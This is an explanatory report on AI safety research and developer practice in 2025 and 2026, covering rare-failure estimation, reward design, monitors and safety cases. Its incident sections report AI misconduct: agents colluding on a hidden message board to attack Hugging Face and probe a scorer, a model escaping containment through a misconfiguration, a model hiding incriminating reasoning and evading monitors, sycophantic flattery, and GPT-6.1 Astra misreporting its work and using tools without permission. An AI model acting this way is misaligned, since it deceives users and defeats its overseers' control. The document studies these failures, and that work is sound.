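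In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to harmful replies. They made an unsafe version q of each model by changing its internal activations as it wrote. The estimated probability of harm for a prompt x is the average, over replies y from q, of

[π(y|x) / q(y|x)] · h(y)

where h(y) is 1 if an automatic judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, while the unsafe version does so half the time. In the simplest case, each harmful reply is 5,000 times less likely under the original model and gets a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling of 500 replies would find no harm 95% of the time.

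Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling of 10,000 replies per prompt and got similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct samples also showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per prompt. The prompts were 313 undisguised harmful requests from a public benchmark.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
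|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small changes in wording also affected the estimated risk. Another model rewrote each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, a factor of 300 million.

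The smallest of these estimates should be treated with caution. Direct sampling can check estimates only down to about one in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out prompts for which it found no harm. If the original model can fail in ways that the unsafe version seldom produces, an estimate from 1,000 samples will usually be too low. For example, the estimate for one request to Qwen2.5-7B was zero, while the estimate for a rewording of it was 14%. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and errors by the judge directly affect the estimates.

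Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method, from October 2026, doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It pauses the model partway through its replies, groups the partial replies by signs of where they are heading, and copies some while dropping others. Suppose 2 of 100 partial replies look risky. The method might replace these with 50 copies that each carry a weight of 0.04%, for a combined 2%, and keep 50 of the rest with a combined weight of 98%. If 5 of the 50 risky copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated chance of harm is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the developer groups the replies, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

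Both methods estimate risk for a fixed prompt. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead estimate how often random prompts make a model output one particular token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give one in a billion. Methods that search through text often found no prompt that triggered the token, so their estimate was zero. A method that recombines the model's internal activations tended to overestimate the risk, an error that Parulekar and Liu say a cautious developer might prefer. They used models with one to four layers, far smaller than any chatbot.

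### Training a model to fail predictably

Even exact risk scores do not help a forecast if the test leaves out the most dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They used the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word as the risk score. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

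They trace the error to several causes. The highest test scores are partly luck, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The true scores may follow a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test leaves out a dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast is too low. A better forecasting formula cannot fix this problem if the model's behavior on common prompts reveals little about its behavior on rare ones.

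In May 2026 they therefore proposed changing the model. Training repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce

sum over the highest deployment scores of weight · (forecast − actual score)²

A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main version therefore uses only the parts of the gradient that would lower a risk score.

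They tested it on a language model instructed never to reveal a password. Adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the data, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. The new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a correction to the forecast each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with traps, the new method and ordinary training did about equally well, with factors of 14 and 15.

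The password result is less useful than it looks, because training also lowered the highest failure probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a risk that small hardly needs an accurate forecast. A version designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. The gain is modest, and training requires scoring a large set of prompts, which is the work that forecasting was meant to avoid. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful to developers who need many forecasts.

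The model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token, so the model might have revealed the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

### When users search for failures

The zero-failure bound, the extreme-value forecast and Parulekar and Liu's estimates all assume that prompts are random draws from the distribution the developer tested. They stop holding when users deliberately choose prompts that cause failures. The forecast for ordinary use was about 100 failures in ten billion queries, or one in a hundred million. But if someone finds a prompt that causes one of these failures and posts it online, 10,000 people can copy it and cause up to 10,000 failures.

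Estimates for a fixed prompt still hold, because they depend only on the model's random choice of tokens. If a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, a user who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and the developer can calculate this in advance. But the estimate does not apply if the user rewords the prompt.

A developer can include some attackers in a forecast. Jones and colleagues generated their dangerous queries with an automated attacker, so their forecasts apply to many more attempts by the same attacker, but not to one who learns from each refusal and changes approach. Schwarzer and Niekum studied a known change in attacks by using only the mildest type in the test set and stronger types in deployment. The original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Their training then reduced it by a factor of 59, but only because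 they had examples of the stronger attacks.

They also prove that a small difference between test and deployment prompts can ruin a forecast. Even when the two distributions are arbitrarily close in both KL divergence and transport distance, the gap between their highest risk scores can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment. A developer therefore cannot assume that the forecast of the worst query still holds just because the mix of prompts has barely changed since the test.

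## What developers do in 2025 and 2026, and where it differs from the proposals

Large developers publish much more about how they test their models than about how they train them. The training objectives they have described maximize an average reward, which can hide harm. To control that harm, they rely on tests, monitors, limits on what a model can access, and managers who can stop a release.

### What developers disclose about training

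DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, gave one of the fuller accounts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used group relative policy optimization, in which a reply's advantage over other replies to the same prompt determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The final stage combined scores from programs that check answers with scores from reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

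Dividing by the standard deviation can hide how much worse a rare catastrophic reply is than a mediocre one. Suppose seven of eight replies get a reward of 1 and the eighth gets 0. The eighth has an advantage of −2.65, and the others have 0.38. If the eighth reply were catastrophic and got −100, its advantage would still be −2.65, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, uses an objective in *Kimi K2* (2025) that subtracts the average without dividing, so the catastrophic reply would count about 100 times as much as the reply that got 0. Both companies still maximize an average. Neither describes a CVaR term, an uncertainty set or a test with a stated confidence level in these two reports. The reports cover models from 2025, and the companies' methods may have changed since.

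Developers of closed models disclose less. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it fine-tunes a model on good responses and then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose weights shape the model's behavior. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules of behavior, and popular with users. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, also from May 2025, Anthropic named human feedback, character training, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies against written principles, but did not give a formula.

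The company statements from 2026 are no more specific. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits "new robustness safety training techniques" for the model's better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, but does not explain the techniques. They could be a form of adversarial training, something like RePULSe, or neither. If such a document doesn't mention CVaR or DRO, that is therefore weak evidence that the developer doesn't use them.

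OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This resembles a published proposal, risk-conditioned fine-tuning, which also gives operators an adjustable level of caution. In the proposal, the setting α is a defined share of the worst replies. OpenAI has not published an equivalent definition for its setting.

Developers also try to remove errors from the reward itself. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends using AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty training tasks, and adjusting graders to penalize attempts to exploit a test. Unlike an ensemble, these fixes can remove an error that every reward model shares, but only if someone notices it first.

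### Test results in place of a bound

Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit of a model's behavior in thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. The results by category in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model are more mixed. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, and the decline was mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated.

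Publishing results by category lets readers see declines that would not show up in an overall score. A constrained method such as Safe RLHF requires more of the developer, who has to choose a limit before training. If Anthropic set a limit for each category in advance, readers could check whether a decline was within it.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a flag requires both bad behavior and a monitor that detects it. If bad behavior fell by only a quarter while the share the monitor detected fell from 90% to 60%, the number of flags would also halve (0.75 × 60/90 = 0.5).

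This possibility is worth checking because OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. The model has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to. These findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and OpenAI's other evaluations also point to better behavior, so the fall in flags may well be real. Estimating the monitor's detection rate separately for each model, on the same kinds of tasks, would show how much of the fall is real.

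The judges may also share errors with the models they judge. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about an earlier Anthropic model, because most of the evaluators came from the same model family. Agreement among them may reflect shared assumptions, as it can in an ensemble of reward models built on one language model. The post argues only that some conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

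### Filters and monitors

Developers add classifiers that block dangerous exchanges regardless of how the model itself would respond. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it works to block fewer harmless requests. Conformal risk control would instead derive the filter's threshold from a stated error limit, but its guarantee holds only for requests that resemble the calibration cases. Attackers change their requests to get past the filter, so the guarantee no longer applies and a wide margin chosen by judgment may protect better. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but how reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly people have searched for one.

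OpenAI also monitors models during training and testing. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The investigators examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or sabotage. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

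Such a monitor can respond to harm spread over many steps, which a filter on single replies would miss. Thirty minutes is a long time for an automated attack, though, so monitoring limits an incident's extent but may not prevent it.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) applies the idea to training. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as a goal, and says the unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

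OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it announced them, and The Indian Express notes that they do not cover the deployment of finished models.

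These rules specify who can stop a run but leave reviewers to decide how much risk is too much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar gap. It commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. High-confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) instead fixes a cost limit τ and a failure probability δ before the test. But a safety case also covers network security, staff procedures and other matters that no cost model scores.

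Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an example of such an argument. It claims that unknown, severe misalignment across all contexts is "very unlikely", and supports this with four separate arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic rates the conclusion of each argument only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

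Combining findings can justify the stronger claim if the findings are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at one to one, and each finding is three times as likely for a well-aligned model as for a misaligned one. Four independent findings would lower the probability of misalignment to 1/82, or 1.2%. But if a single weakness could produce all four, they might count as only one finding, and the probability would be 25%. One such weakness could be the model's ability to recognize tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may do this more often than it believes. This would also undermine a statistical guarantee, because if a model behaves differently in tests, even a large number of calibration cases won't represent how it behaves in use.

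Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change shows that evidence can move the assessment, but readers cannot tell from these words alone how far it moved.

Outsiders have started to check some of these arguments. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the independent assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. It can publish unfavorable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will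 get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

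According to OpenAI's account from May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 and a flattering one 0, while user ratings score the honest reply 0 and the flattering one 1. The reference policy gives each reply half the time, and β is 0.5.

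| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 60% |

The primary signal scores both replies as before in every row. The model becomes more flattering only because that signal counts for less.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update.

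The case would have broken the assumption that the learned reward has no bias shared by all the comparisons. If users tend to reward agreement, all the models in an ensemble trained on their ratings can learn that bias, and the ensemble then gives no warning. Extra ratings from the same users would only make the biased estimate more precise. A user test that also asked whether people liked the replies would not expose the problem either.

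A constraint could have helped. If OpenAI had scored sycophancy as a cost and set a limit on it, a Lagrange multiplier would have increased the weight on that cost as the new signal pushed the model toward flattery. But OpenAI would have needed a cost model, so someone would have had to identify sycophancy as a harm worth measuring before the release.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message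 board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Calculations about rare failures usually treat test runs as independent. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would be expected to join, and 700 joining would be practically impossible. When agents communicate, failures are more likely to spread between them. Communication also makes test runs without failures weaker evidence of a low failure rate. After 1,200 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.25%, but 1,200 runs that influence one another may provide little more evidence than a single run.

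The attack also happened during a test. HC-RLHF's safety test assumes that running an unsafe candidate does no damage, which is reasonable when the candidate writes text that nobody acts on. But an agent that can run code and reach a network can cause harm before the test produces a result. Chen, Huang and colleagues' safe exploration method limits harm during training, but the developer has to start with a model already known to be safe by some margin.

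OpenAI responded mainly with stronger containment. It halted runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and later restored a more limited route. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI relies heavily on security during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

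Containment also failed in September, when an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning on October 1 with additional safeguards, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, later found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

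Cutting off the internet also makes test results harder to apply to deployment, where a model trained and tested in a closed environment may encounter live websites, other people's accounts and unfamiliar software. A bound calibrated in the closed environment does not automatically hold under these conditions. Calibrating on the live internet would expose outsiders to a model whose safety developers haven't established.

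### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems researchers found in internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

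Both faults are hard to detect with a cost model that scores only the final reply. If an agent reports that it ran all the software's tests and they passed, the message looks the same whether or not it ran them. The cost model must give both cases the same score, so measured harm can stay below the limit however often the agent lies. Actions that exceed a user's authorization are also hard to detect, because one user may have authorized an action that another did not. To judge either fault, a grader needs a record of the agent's actions and of the permissions it had.

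OpenAI found these faults in its tests and declined to release the model, much as HC-RLHF can return no model when a test fails. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs. Each new run would be another attempt to pass, but the HC-RLHF theorem covers only one attempt. A developer could keep the total probability of a wrong release at δ by allowing δ/2 for the first attempt, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. With δ = 10%, the fifth attempt would be allowed 0.3% and would need about 2.8 times as many test replies as the first for the same margin. The guarantee also requires that training not use the test data, either directly or through changes that developers make after studying the failures.

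This last condition conflicts with good engineering, because developers want to learn from each failure. OpenAI, for example, uses regression tests to check that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Such tests can show that a known weakness has not returned, but they do not estimate how often new ones will appear. A developer who also wanted that estimate could keep a separate set of cases hidden from the training team and replace it after use.

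### From single replies to long tasks

Most experiments with the proposed training methods used models with at most 8 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The mathematics of a held-out test does not depend on model size, so HC-RLHF's safety test could apply to a much larger model without a new proof. Claims that a method trains stably, or makes a model safer with little loss of helpfulness, rest on experiments and may not hold for larger models.

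Nearly all those experiments also scored single replies, whereas an agent takes many actions in a row, any of which can do harm. If each action independently causes serious harm with probability p, the chance that at least one action in an n-step task does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of harm per action | 50 actions | 500 actions | 5,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
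| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

An agent's actions are not independent in practice, and persistence can increase the risk because an agent that meets an obstacle may keep trying ways around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. It built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

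Long tasks create a further problem for methods that assume unchanged prompts. In a single exchange, the user's question does not depend on the model, but an agent's later inputs include the results of its own earlier actions, such as files it has changed or error messages it has caused. Retraining the model therefore changes its later inputs, even if users make the same requests. Conformal policy control corrects for changes in the model's replies by weighting old cases, but over hundreds of steps the weights can become so extreme that only a few old cases have any influence. Fresh calibration on whole tasks avoids this but requires much more testing. If HC-RLHF's 4,000 test prompts were tasks that each took an agent an hour, every candidate model would need 4,000 agent-hours of testing, plus the work of judging the records.

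Developers respond to change by revising their tests. Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents to its alignment tests, and says the tests still have limits. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations after Astra's release and published the model's results on the new versions. Revised tests can cover more of what agents now do, but scores from different years are hard to compare unless developers also run the old model on the new test.

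Safeguards also take computing power away from other uses. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI estimates its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. With the same 20%, a system that discards unsafe replies and tries again could reject at most one reply in six, even if scoring the replies took no computing. Conformal tail risk control and consensus sampling can both need far more extra computing than that. Rejecting the result of a long agent task may mean repeating hours of work, and it doesn't undo any changes the agent has already made to outside systems.
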